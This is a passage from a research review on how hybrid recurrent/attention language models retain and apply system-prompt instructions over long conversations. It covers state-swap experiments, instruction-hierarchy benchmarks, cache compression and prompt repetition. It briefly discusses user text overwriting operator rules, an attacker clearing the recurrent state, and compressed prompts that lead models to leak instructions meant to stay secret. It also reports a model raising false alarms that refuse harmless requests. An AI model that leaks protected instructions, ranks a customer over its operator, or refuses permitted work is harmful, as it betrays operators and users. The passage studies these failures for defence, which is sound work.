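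If an early instruction is lost through decay, the loss should depend on the distance from the instruction, regardless of topic. Repeating the system prompt every few thousand tokens should restore the instruction. Some rules would also be reinforced by the assistant's own output. An assistant that answers in Portuguese keeps adding Portuguese to its recent context, which should sustain the language rule even after the original instruction has faded. A refund limit that nobody mentions for two hundred messages would not be reinforced in this way.

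With overwriting, an instruction's similarity to later text should matter more than its distance back in the context. A long discussion of refunds would damage the refund rule more than an equally long discussion of delivery times. If a customer states a different limit, the layer may write it under nearly the same key, and with the delta rule the later version tends to replace the earlier one, regardless of who wrote it. The model would then appear to have ranked the customer above the operator, even though the state no longer held the operator's limit. An attacker could also try to clear the state.

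If the model instead fails because the text has run past its trained length, it should follow its prompt normally up to roughly that length and then get worse in many ways at once, including in the quality of its writing. A short period of extra training should fix this, and models trained on very long texts should rarely have the problem.

The recall experiments also suggest that a model may never have learned to retain a rule through unrelated text. If so, system prompts could fail within a few thousand tokens, well before the state is full. Training on long conversations in which later replies depend on an early rule should then help without changing the architecture, though fine-tuning for other purposes might undo the gain. If the result from Boesch and Wee's converted models applies here too, the improvement would be largest for rules that resemble those in training and smallest for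 unusual rules specific to one operator.

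## Which part of a hybrid model carries an instruction

In a hybrid model, the attention layers still hold an operator's rule in full after the recurrent state has lost it, but this copy protects the rule only if the model uses it when writing a reply. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found that small hybrids look up facts through the KV cache but take the language and style of their replies largely from the recurrent state. These models therefore mostly do not use the attention layers' copy of instructions about language and style.

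### Answering with only one memory

The main method, split-prefill, cuts a prompt into a context and a question. Reading the context fills both the KV cache and the recurrent state. The experimenters save these, then have the model read the question with both restored, with only the cache, or with only the state. The question is the same each time and the model reads it normally, so any difference in the answers comes from what the model carried over from the context.

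An implementation detail can make the state look useless in such a test. Most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored state only if the next tokens arrive one at a time. If the question arrives as a block, the code ignores the state and starts from zero, without an error message. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked for each model that restoring the state changed the output scores. In one model the largest change was exactly zero until they fed in the question token by token, which raised it to 12.1.

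The study used four small tasks. Two test exact retrieval. In one, the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the question asks for the value of one key. In the other, the context is a list of 4 to 10 items and the question asks for the item at a given position. The remaining two tasks test behaviour. In the language task, the context tells the model to answer only in a certain language, one of 18, and an ordinary question in English follows. In the persona task, the context describes a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, and the question is neutral. A language-identification program scored the language task, and a separate language model judged whether replies fitted the persona.

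The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, an interleaved hybrid, and Falcon-H1-3B, a parallel one.

| Task | Model | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Item at a list position | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Reply in the required language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 1% | 70% |
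| | Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Reply in persona | Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy on exact retrieval with only the cache, and none with only the state. For the reply language, the state alone was enough in 70 to 80% of cases and the cache alone in about 1%. Persona shows the same pattern, but less sharply.

The zeros are surprising, because purely recurrent models can recall at least some pairs from their state. A likely explanation is that a recurrent layer trained alongside attention never has to learn exact lookup, because the attention layers do it. Lack of room in the state can't be the reason, since some of the lists had only four items.

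### Crossing two contexts

Both one-memory conditions put the model in a situation it never met in training, because it normally updates the cache and the state together. With only the cache, the recurrent layers start with an empty state in the middle of a user's message, without the marker that opens the user's turn. With only the state, the attention layers have no earlier tokens to attend to. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch, rather than missing information, could cause some of the failures.

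Their second method, state-swap, partly answers the objection. They wrote pairs of contexts in the same format, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. For example, one might store "red" under a key and require French, while the other stored "blue" under the same key and required German. The model read each context separately. The experimenters then combined the KV cache from the French context with the recurrent state from the German one and asked for the key's value. Both memories therefore held content from ordinary text.

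Qwen3.5-4B replied with the value from the French context in a German sentence every time, and Falcon-H1-3B did the equivalent in at least 99% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the one-memory tests because the cache held an intact instruction to answer in French, yet the model followed the German instruction, which had left a trace only in the state. The answer is still partial, because no ordinary conversation produces a cache and a state that disagree, and the swap tested language but not persona.

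The split also appears in larger models and other designs, with exceptions. Retrieval from the state alone was 0% in every model except Falcon-H1-34B, which scored 2% on lists. The behavioural results vary more. The last column gives the share of swapped cases in which the reply language followed the state, for each direction of the swap.

| Model | Language, state only | Language, cache only | Persona, state only | Persona, cache only | Language follows the state after a swap |
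|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 1% | 63% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83% | 8% | 66% | 31% | 95–96% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 61% | 5% | 25% | 29% | 87–89% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 41% | 25% | 18% | 33% | 71–72% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 77% | 0% | 80% | 14% | 98–100% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 72% | 1% | 94% | 8% | 94–96% |
| Jamba2-3B | 55% | 7% | 75% | 36% | 90–92% |

In the two larger Falcon models, persona came through slightly better from the cache than from the state. As Falcon models grew from 3 to 7 to 34 billion parameters, language following from the state alone fell from 79% to 61% to 41%, while language following from the cache alone rose from 1% to 5% to 25%. Qwen3.5 shows no such decline, although its largest version also got more from the cache than the smaller ones did. The 27- and 34-billion-parameter results come from one run each, and three sizes of one family are weak evidence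 for a trend. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the clean split in small hybrids holds in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Naming the language without using it

Suppose the context says to answer only in French and the model keeps only its KV cache. If the user asks "How are you?", the model answers "Hello!" If the user asks which language it should answer in, it says "French." If the model keeps only its state instead, it answers "Bonjour!" and "Français" to the same questions.

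Afendulev and colleagues asked each model the question about the language for 20 languages. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time and its name in the language itself 5% of the time. With only the state, the figures were 10% and 95%. A model already writing French would naturally answer "Français", so the 95% need not mean that the state can be queried for the instruction. Falcon-H1-7B also named the language correctly from the cache every time, almost always in English. The other two Falcon models fit the pattern poorly. Falcon-H1-3B gave the name in the required language 40% of the time from the cache alone, compared with 10% from the state, and Falcon-H1-34B often named the language in English from the state. The evidence for a split in Falcon therefore depends on the larger test of ordinary replies and on the swaps.

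Another experiment suggests why a model might recall an instruction and still not apply it. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how Qwen3.5-9B finds a value in a dictionary of eight entries. One attention layer does most of the lookup, and three recurrent layers come just before it. They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and, shortly before the end, copied the state of those three layers from one prompt to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that supplied the state, although the text of the prompt it was processing had not changed. The recurrent layers therefore determine which entry the attention layer looks for.

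This fits the split-prefill results. In those experiments, the model reads the question after the cut, so even recurrent layers that start from zero can build the right query from the question's words. A question about the reply language directs attention to the instruction. A greeting mentions no language, so the recurrent layers may not build a query that matches the instruction, and attention then fails to retrieve it from the cache. Nobody has tested this explanation, and larger models may depend less on any one route. In Qwen3.5-27B, Zeng and colleagues had to transplant the output of five blocks of recurrent layers together to redirect the answer, and removing the same blocks left accuracy at 100%.

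The cache alone fails even at retrieval when the question comes before the cut. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) built a system that converts one model's memory into another's format, so that the second model can take over a conversation without rereading it. The converted memory covered the whole prompt, including the question, and the receiving model read only the marker that opens its own turn. With both the cache and the recurrent state converted, Qwen3.8-27B found a hidden access code in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. It found none when the recurrent state was left empty or when it had only the state. Without the state, 237 of its 300 responses to reading-comprehension questions began a new system message instead of answering. The state apparently carries the information that someone has asked a question and a reply is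 due.

### Familiar words, lost combinations

A state that can't return a particular item might still hold vaguer information about what the model has read. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with word lists that psychologists use to produce false memories in people. The context lists words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", but not "sleep", and the question is whether the exact word "sleep" was on the list.

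With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes in 87% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 89% and Falcon-H1-3B in 45%. They answered yes to unrelated absent words in at most 10% of cases, so they were not answering yes to everything. With only the cache, the models were wrong at most 5% of the time, and with both memories they made no errors. The state seems to preserve the topic of the list but not which words were on it.

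A harder test used words made from parts of listed words, such as "sunlight" when the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly identified 32% of these recombined words as being on the list. The rate was 18% when the list contained only the first part of the word and 5% when it contained only the second. The model correctly identified 53% of the compound words that were on the list. The state therefore held some evidence of the parts but only a weak record of which parts had occurred together. Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B showed the same effect at lower rates.

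These results are less general than the retrieval results. Falcon-H1-7B accepted so many absent words of every kind that its answers provide little evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, the state alone and the cache alone each produced false memories for 29% of associated words, and the model mistakenly accepted recombined words no more often than words with one familiar part.

If the state loses track of which pieces of information belong together, it could keep an operator's refund limit but lose the fact that the operator set it. That would matter for the instruction hierarchy, and a hybrid would have to recover the connection through attention. However, word lists are very different from conflicting instructions, and no experiment has looked for this error in conflicting instructions.

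### Removing whole components

Ablation studies, an older method that switches off part of a network to find out what it does, agree with split-prefill on recall. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of essays and asked three hybrids for it: two RecurrentGemma models from Google and AI21's Jamba-Mini-1.6. In the main test, attention was on while the models read the prompt and off while they wrote the answer. All three scored 0%, and repeating the context and the question did not help. In Jamba, about 15% of the attention heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval.

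Removing all attention from Jamba lowered its score by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tests, but by about 42 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. So the model can still do much of what it does with short text without attention, but it does worse on harder tasks.

Recall is also concentrated in a few heads in a hybrid converted from a small Llama transformer. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a conversion that kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval in the original model and replaced the other 492 with state-space heads. When heads were then removed individually, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. Because the 20 heads were chosen for their role in retrieval, the result shows that this role survived conversion,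 but not that training would always produce it.

Ablation is much less informative about behaviour. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either all the attention components or all the recurrent components from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

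| Model | Intact | Without attention | Without recurrent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Qwen comparison exaggerates the difference, because it removes 18 recurrent layers but only 6 attention layers, and removing a layer also removes its feed-forward part. In Falcon, the experimenters could switch off one kind of head in every layer and leave the rest intact, and recurrence still mattered far more for prediction. Yet on MMLU, both models fell to around the 25% expected from guessing, whichever part was removed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components lowered average benchmark accuracy by as much.

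Borobia and colleagues' results support their conclusion that the models use both components. But an ablated model loses its ability to process the current sentence as well as its memory of earlier ones, so we can't tell from a failure which component carried an instruction. Split-prefill leaves every layer working and removes only what the model carried over from the context. This is the main reason to give it more weight here, although its conditions are also artificial.

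### Evidence from long contexts

The experiments on instructions used very short contexts. In the language task, the context is essentially one sentence, followed immediately by the question. Research on longer contexts has mostly measured recall, which again depends mostly on the attention layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested hybrids converted from transformers on facts hidden in up to 256,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on worked mathematical solutions, HypeNet-9B's score on one such test at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. In the 5-billion-parameter version, restoring only the attention layers' earlier query and key weights, which determine where attention looks, raised accuracy on a related test from 65.4% to 76.4%.

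Improving long-range recall may mean keeping less in the recurrent state. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and compared linear-attention hybrids with hybrids whose local layers attend to a sliding window of recent tokens. The linear-attention hybrids did better within the training length and worse beyond it. Liu and colleagues then restricted the linear-attention layers to a window of recent text and left more distant text to full attention. With this change, a model trained on 4,000-token sequences found a hidden fact in 64,000 tokens every time. If a hybrid follows its reply-language instruction through the recurrent state, the same change would remove an early instruction from that state once it fell outside the window, and the recall test would not detect the loss.

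Hybrids also differ in how they retrieve. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) briefly compares Qwen3.5 4B, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B. Qwen retrieved items much as ordinary transformers with rotary position encoding do. The other two were near the edge of the range for those transformers and made unusually little use of one retrieval mechanism found in other models. Results from one hybrid family may therefore not apply to another.

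Two studies that pass memory from one model to another show the recurrent state's influence after longer texts. In one, *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) had Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens and passed its memory to the 9-billion-parameter version, which then predicted the next 64 tokens. The translated KV cache alone gave the larger model about 12% of the benefit that reading the text itself would give over starting with no memory. Adding the recurrent state raised this to about 81%. The cache translation was imperfect, and predicting the next few words depends heavily on recent text, so this result does not show that the state still held anything from the beginning of the text.

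In the other study, Kvedaras and Rasymas noticed that one model's habits could transfer to another along with its state. Qwen3.5-27B starts 32% of its answers to reading-comprehension questions with a space, and Qwen3.8-27B never does. When Qwen3.8 continued from a copy of Qwen3.5's state, it started 28% of its answers with a space. A mathematical correction that made the state more like Qwen3.8's own removed the habit entirely.

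Kvedaras and Rasymas also found a change in refusals. When asked for a hidden access code, Qwen3.8 refuses 2 times in 100 on the grounds that the code is sensitive, and Qwen3.5 never refuses. When Qwen3.5 continued from a corrected copy of Qwen3.8's state, it refused 6 times in 100. They interpret this as a safety policy that transferred with the state, but warn that the evidence consists of two markers in one pair of models. With a plain copy of the state, which should carry Qwen3.8's habits more faithfully, Qwen3.5 found every code and never refused. The correction itself may instead have pushed the state in a direction that triggers refusal. Either way, the result suggests that changes to a recurrent state can alter whether a model refuses, even though the disposition to refuse is in its weights.

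### Recalling a rule without obeying it

If behavioural instructions generally travel through the recurrent state, a hybrid's attention layers protect these instructions less than they seem to. Those layers preserve the text of the system prompt, but the model's tendency to act on it depends on the fixed-size state, which can decay or be overwritten. Late in a long conversation, a bank's assistant that was told to reply in Portuguese might correctly report that instruction, but in English. Tests that hide a fact in a long text would not detect this problem, and neither would asking the assistant to recite its rules. An evaluator would have to check whether its ordinary replies follow them.

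This might not happen. The experiments show that the state carries a fresh instruction, but they don't show that the model still depends on the state for an instruction it read 100,000 tokens ago. Training on long conversations could teach a hybrid to use the cache for old instructions. The attention layers could also refresh the state, because their output feeds the recurrent layers above them at every token. The 1% scores show that this refresh did not happen within a short question in small models, but Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction from the cache alone a quarter of the time.

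The kind of rule probably matters too. A reply language or a persona affects every sentence and takes very little information to specify. Choosing among 18 languages, for example, takes about four bits. A refund limit matters only when someone asks for a refund, and then the model needs the exact number. This resembles the dictionary task, in which the question directs attention to the right entry, so a hybrid might apply the limit through its cache even after the state has lost it. A ban on recommending shares, or a rule against showing account details to an unverified customer, has elements of both kinds. Afendulev and colleagues did not test any of these, refusal, or the ranking of conflicting instructions, and they placed their instructions in the user's message rather than in a system prompt.

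None of these studies measured whether a hybrid obeys an instruction at long context and which memory it uses to do so. An experimenter could test this with existing tools by putting a rule in the system prompt and adding tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated conversation. They could then restore the cache and the state separately, or swap the state with one from a conversation under a different rule. They could score both whether the model can state the rule and whether it follows it, to see if the two scores diverge as the context grows.

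## System prompts and instruction priority as the context grows

A transformer keeps its entire system prompt in the cache, yet transformers also stop following their prompts in long conversations. To show that bounded memory harms prompt-following, an experimenter therefore has to find that it declines more steeply in a bounded-memory model than in a comparable transformer.

### Instruction drift in transformers

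In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. At each round they replaced the latest user message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program. For instance, if the system prompt required French, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. The 100 system prompts covered answer formats, multiple-choice replies, characters, memorized facts and languages.

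Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. It still drifted from its own prompt when the partner had none, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues suspected that models follow the system prompt less as a conversation goes on because they pay less attention to it. In one head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They note that this shows only that attention and adherence decline together. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt at run time. It balanced adherence and general performance better than two other methods. Split-softmax requires the prompt to still be in the cache, so it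 has no direct equivalent in a purely recurrent layer.

Newer models with much longer contexts still drift. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has no recurrent state, a system prompt that included a rule to respond only in English. The last user message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. With one harmless exchange between the system prompt and that request, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time. With eight, it never kept to English. But when asked whether the last message conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether its own reply had broken one, it answered correctly almost every time.

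Gemma could therefore still retrieve the rule, much like the small hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, which could name the required language but didn't use it. This similarity makes failures in hybrids harder to diagnose, because when a hybrid can state its rule at the end of a long conversation but breaks it, the recurrent state may be the cause, but a model without one can fail in the same way.

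### How developers train and score the hierarchy

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the instruction hierarchy from ordinary instruction following, in which a model only has to satisfy the instruction it was given. According to Kariyappa and Suh, Wallace and colleagues introduced the framework in 2024 and made a model more robust by fine-tuning it on artificial conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) surveys later methods. Some use reinforcement learning to reward the model for resolving conflicts correctly, with programs that check the answers. Another adds a learned marker to every input token to show whether it came from the system, the user or a document.

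A typical benchmark pairs a system instruction with a lower-ranking message that contradicts it, then checks which one the model follows. IHEval (2025) covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. According to the same survey, models scored far lower on IHEval when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. Another study in the survey found that models responded more to social signs of authority than to the official ranking.

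Many such tests use simple rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) introduced a more realistic set, RealGuardrails, with 14 system prompts adapted from real applications. Its 239 handwritten cases include requests that conflict with the system prompt. Another 504 cases contain worked examples of unrelated tasks, meant to distract the model.

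Kariyappa and Suh tested the effect of length by taking conflicts from IHEval and inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user message that contradicted it. At each length, they used 541 conflicts over output format and 1,860 over safety rules, such as not revealing a protected string. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They do not discuss architecture, but the Qwen model is probably a hybrid, since Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 both are.

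Violations generally increased with distance, especially for format rules. Kariyappa and Suh then read the models' written reasoning to see where each failure began. A model could overlook the relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and still give the wrong reply.

Qwen's format failures were mostly ranking errors when nothing was inserted. As the distance grew, its reasoning more often left out the system instruction altogether. A model losing the instruction from memory would behave this way, but Gemma shifted in the same direction, with fewer failures overall. An instruction missing from the reasoning may also still be retrievable, as it was in Gemma's language test.

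Qwen failed on safety rules more often than the other two, mainly because it ranked the instructions wrongly after identifying them. Better training might fix this, but more memory would not.

### Remembering who gave an instruction

In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant only has to report the email, but if the user has asked it to answer the emails, answering this question would break the rule. To respond correctly, the assistant has to keep track of the rule, the fact that the operator set it, and the user's task.

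Two bits are enough to record which of four ranks an instruction's source has, but keeping that label attached to the right instruction is harder. In a transformer, each token's cache entry can reflect the role marker that came before it. A recurrent layer adds text from every source to the same state, where a number from the customer can blur or replace the operator's.

Adding a source marker to every token might therefore help recurrent layers in particular, because keys computed from the operator's words would then differ from keys computed from the customer's, even when both discuss refunds. Both this benefit and the risk it addresses are conjectures.

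### Rule-keeping in two hybrids

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It covers twelve models, including the hybrids Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Qwen3.5-397B. A simulated user asks the model to investigate a fault in a web application and, in the second turn, tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge eight formatting rules. Three rules require something, such as an incident number in every reply, and the other five forbid something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user requests a detailed report, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

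Gamage ran each test with and without the definitions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which add about 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of reports without bullet points for the four models whose results are broken down by rule. Nearly every figure comes from 30 trials, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction.

| Model | Extra tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
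|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | No | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| | Yes | 10% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (hybrid) | No | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| | Yes | 43% | 37% | 40% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 675B (transformer) | No | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| | Yes | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B (transformer) | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
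| | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Without the extra tools, Qwen and Mistral declined almost in parallel. Nemotron fell early and then showed no clear trend. Gemma never used a bullet point. The two transformers differ from each other far more than Qwen differs from Mistral.

At turn 25 without extra tools, 40% of Nemotron's reports and 97% of Qwen's broke at least one of the eight rules. Among open models without recurrent layers, the share was 0% for Gemma, 20% for Kimi K2.5, 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and 83% for Mistral. No two of these models match in size, training data or post-training. Differences in post-training, or in how readily each model uses bullet points by default, probably matter more here than architecture.

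The results with extra tools weakly suggest that the hybrids are more fragile. At turn 5, adding the tools lowered adherence to the bullet-point rule by 50 points in Qwen and about 33 in Nemotron, compared with 23 in Mistral and none in Gemma. This is the order one would expect if the recurrent states were filling up.

Length may not be the reason, however. Gamage tried neutral tool definitions of similar length on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which did much less harm in Gemini and no extra harm in Llama. The content of the cloud tools therefore mattered more than their length, at least in those two models. Gamage did not run this control on the hybrids. Chat software also usually places tool definitions at the start of the context. If it did so here, the definitions came before the rules and did not increase the distance between the rules and the report.

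As the context grew, the models followed requirements more reliably than prohibitions. Qwen and Mistral included the incident number in every report at every depth, although Qwen left out a required closing marker in more than half of its reports. Each reply with the number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges that some of the decline in compliance may come from the model copying its earlier mistakes.

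These results provide little evidence about system prompts themselves, because the rules were in a file. The hierarchy gives text from files the lowest priority, although here the user had told the model to follow the file. The longest contexts were also only about 35,000 tokens, a small fraction of what these hybrids can process.

### Scores in developers' reports

Developers test much longer contexts, but mainly for recall. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, compares the model with another hybrid and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a transformer of similar total size. The table gives the report's scores in percent.

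| Test | Nemotron 3 Super 120B (hybrid) | Qwen3.5-122B (hybrid) | gpt-oss-120b (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (mostly retrieval), 256,000 tokens | 96.8 | 96.7 | 52.3 |
| RULER, 512,000 tokens | 95.2 | 96.0 | 46.7 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents, about 100,000 tokens) | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.0 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over several turns) | 55.2 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
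| IFBench (rules for the output) | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |

The two hybrids lead the transformer, gpt-oss-120b, by about 44 points on retrieval at 256,000 tokens, but this gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, because gpt-oss-120b has a context limit of about 131,000 tokens. The models also differ in training data, post-training and the number of parameters they use per token, and NVIDIA took some of the competitors' scores from other sources. Still, the results show that a model can lead by a wide margin on retrieval without leading on instruction following, since on multi-turn instructions one hybrid scores three points higher than the transformer and the other three points lower.

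Two later NVIDIA hybrids show the same separation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 82.9% on IFBench but 63.3% on GraphWalks, where a model must trace connections through a graph listed in up to a million tokens. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores lower on IFBench (70.9%) but higher on GraphWalks (89.7%). DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has no recurrent state, falls between them on both tests (76.2% and 65.4%), so neither test distinguishes the hybrids from a model without recurrent state.

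Small gaps between models on such tests mean little. NVIDIA's two reports list scores of 73.8% and 67.6% on IFBench for the same Qwen3.5-122B, presumably because the evaluation procedures differ. Neither report breaks down instruction-following scores by context length or tests conflicts between system and user instructions.

Retrieval gets harder for hybrids as the context grows. Before post-training, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 95.3% on RULER at 64,000 tokens and 76.8% at one million, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Long-context comparisons of purely recurrent models also mostly measure recall. In *Integral DeltaNet*, a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than a transformer on the easiest hidden-fact test and much worse on the hardest.

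A high recall score is weak evidence that a model will follow its instructions. The model may retrieve a rule only when a question points to it, or retrieve it and still not apply it. Recall tests also contain no competing instructions, so they don't measure whether a model prioritizes its sources correctly. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't retrieve a rule is unlikely to apply it.

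*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. It compares two 25-billion-parameter models trained on the same 480 billion tokens, one with full attention in every layer and one with Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four. The hybrid scored higher on eight of nine tests and averaged 53.8%, against 49.9% for the full-attention model. All nine tests measure knowledge, reasoning, languages or code.

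The same work shows why such results can't settle questions about behaviour. When the Qwen team removed the position information from the attention layers, pretraining results hardly changed, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Recurrence could likewise affect instruction following in ways that appear only after post-training.

No known study compares how well a hybrid and a transformer with the same training data and post-training follow instructions as the context grows. Pairs like Alibaba's would be a good starting point.

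### What a compressed cache loses

Researchers can also limit a transformer's memory with KV-cache compression, which deletes some of the stored keys and values to save space. This is useful for experiments because the same model can run with and without the limit, so any difference comes from the missing memory.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five compression methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Among these, StreamingLLM keeps the first few and most recent tokens, H2O keeps those that have received the most attention, and K-Norm chooses tokens by the size of their keys.

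Compression affected instructions unevenly. With StreamingLLM, Llama followed a rule about the reply language almost perfectly under light compression, but quickly stopped following it as compression increased. Performance also deteriorated sooner when a prompt contained several instructions rather than one.

Chen and colleagues then wrote system prompts that ordered the model to keep its instructions secret and then gave an ordinary task instruction, such as a format rule. They compressed only the system prompt. As they deleted more of it, the models still followed the task instruction but began to reveal it to users who simply asked. At the highest compression, leaks declined again because the models no longer had enough of the text to repeat.

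A partial loss of memory was therefore worse for secrecy than a nearly complete one, because after a partial loss the models still had the secret but had lost the instruction not to reveal it. If recurrent states lose information unevenly, recurrent models might go through a similar stage as a conversation grows.

This happened mostly because the compression methods tended to delete more of the secrecy order than of the task instruction. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy order last, the task instruction deteriorated quickly instead, although the pattern did not reverse completely. A rule's survival depended on its position, the compression method and the model, not on its importance to the operator.

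Protecting the key sentence of the secrecy order from deletion helped, and so did deleting an equal share of each instruction. Chen and colleagues scored the improvement as the average of the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage. Both changes raised StreamingLLM's score by 0.17 to 0.22, out of a maximum of 1. Gains for the other methods ranged from almost nothing to 0.12.

A compressed cache is an imperfect analogy for a recurrent state. Its surviving entries stay exact, whereas a recurrent state blends its entries. The two transformers were also not trained with a compressed cache, while a recurrent model is trained under its memory limit from the start and may handle it better. Finally, Chen and colleagues compressed a fixed prompt in advance, so they did not test whether a rule survives a long conversation.

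Evidence on longer sessions comes from agents whose software condenses the context once it gets too long. In *Governance Decay* (2026), each test session starts with a policy, continues with harmless work until the software condenses the history, and ends with a request that would break the policy. Across nine tasks and seven models, violations increased mainly for rules specific to one organization, which a model would have no reason to follow without the policy. The models largely kept following safety norms that they enforced on their own.

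We would expect this pattern if a system prompt depends on memory and a trained refusal does not. It supports that distinction for bounded memory in general. But the software around the model imposed the memory limit here, so we can't infer from this result how quickly a recurrent state loses a rule.

### Repeating the system prompt

Repeating an instruction later in the context should help if distance weakens it. Li and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt before each user message, but split-softmax balanced adherence and performance better.

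Kariyappa and Suh added a short system message after the conflicting user message. In it they told the model to follow the highest-ranking instruction but did not restate that instruction. Violations of format rules fell sharply in Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. This seems to contradict the IHEval result that stating the hierarchy helps little, but the reminder's late position and the newer models could both explain the difference. The effect on safety rules was mixed, and Claude sometimes did worse with the reminder.

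More specific feedback worked better. In one variant, the model drafts a reply, checks it against the earlier instructions and rewrites it if necessary. This reduced format violations by 81 to 99% but increased the median response time by 48%. Checking the user's message while the model replies added only 17%, but it can't catch mistakes in the reply. When reviewing its own drafts, Claude also raised false alarms on 14% of harmless format requests and 21% of harmless requests in the safety set.

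Both checks can reuse the stored conversation in a transformer, but a hybrid also needs the recurrent state from the exact point where each check begins. *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes a system that saves this state after each finished turn, so the checks should be practical in hybrids too.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. These intervals come from the decline curves in tests without extra tools, and are roughly when half of the reports contain bullet points. An operator who cares about a rule would want to repeat it well before then. With extra tools, Qwen followed the rule in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so a seven-turn schedule would start too late.

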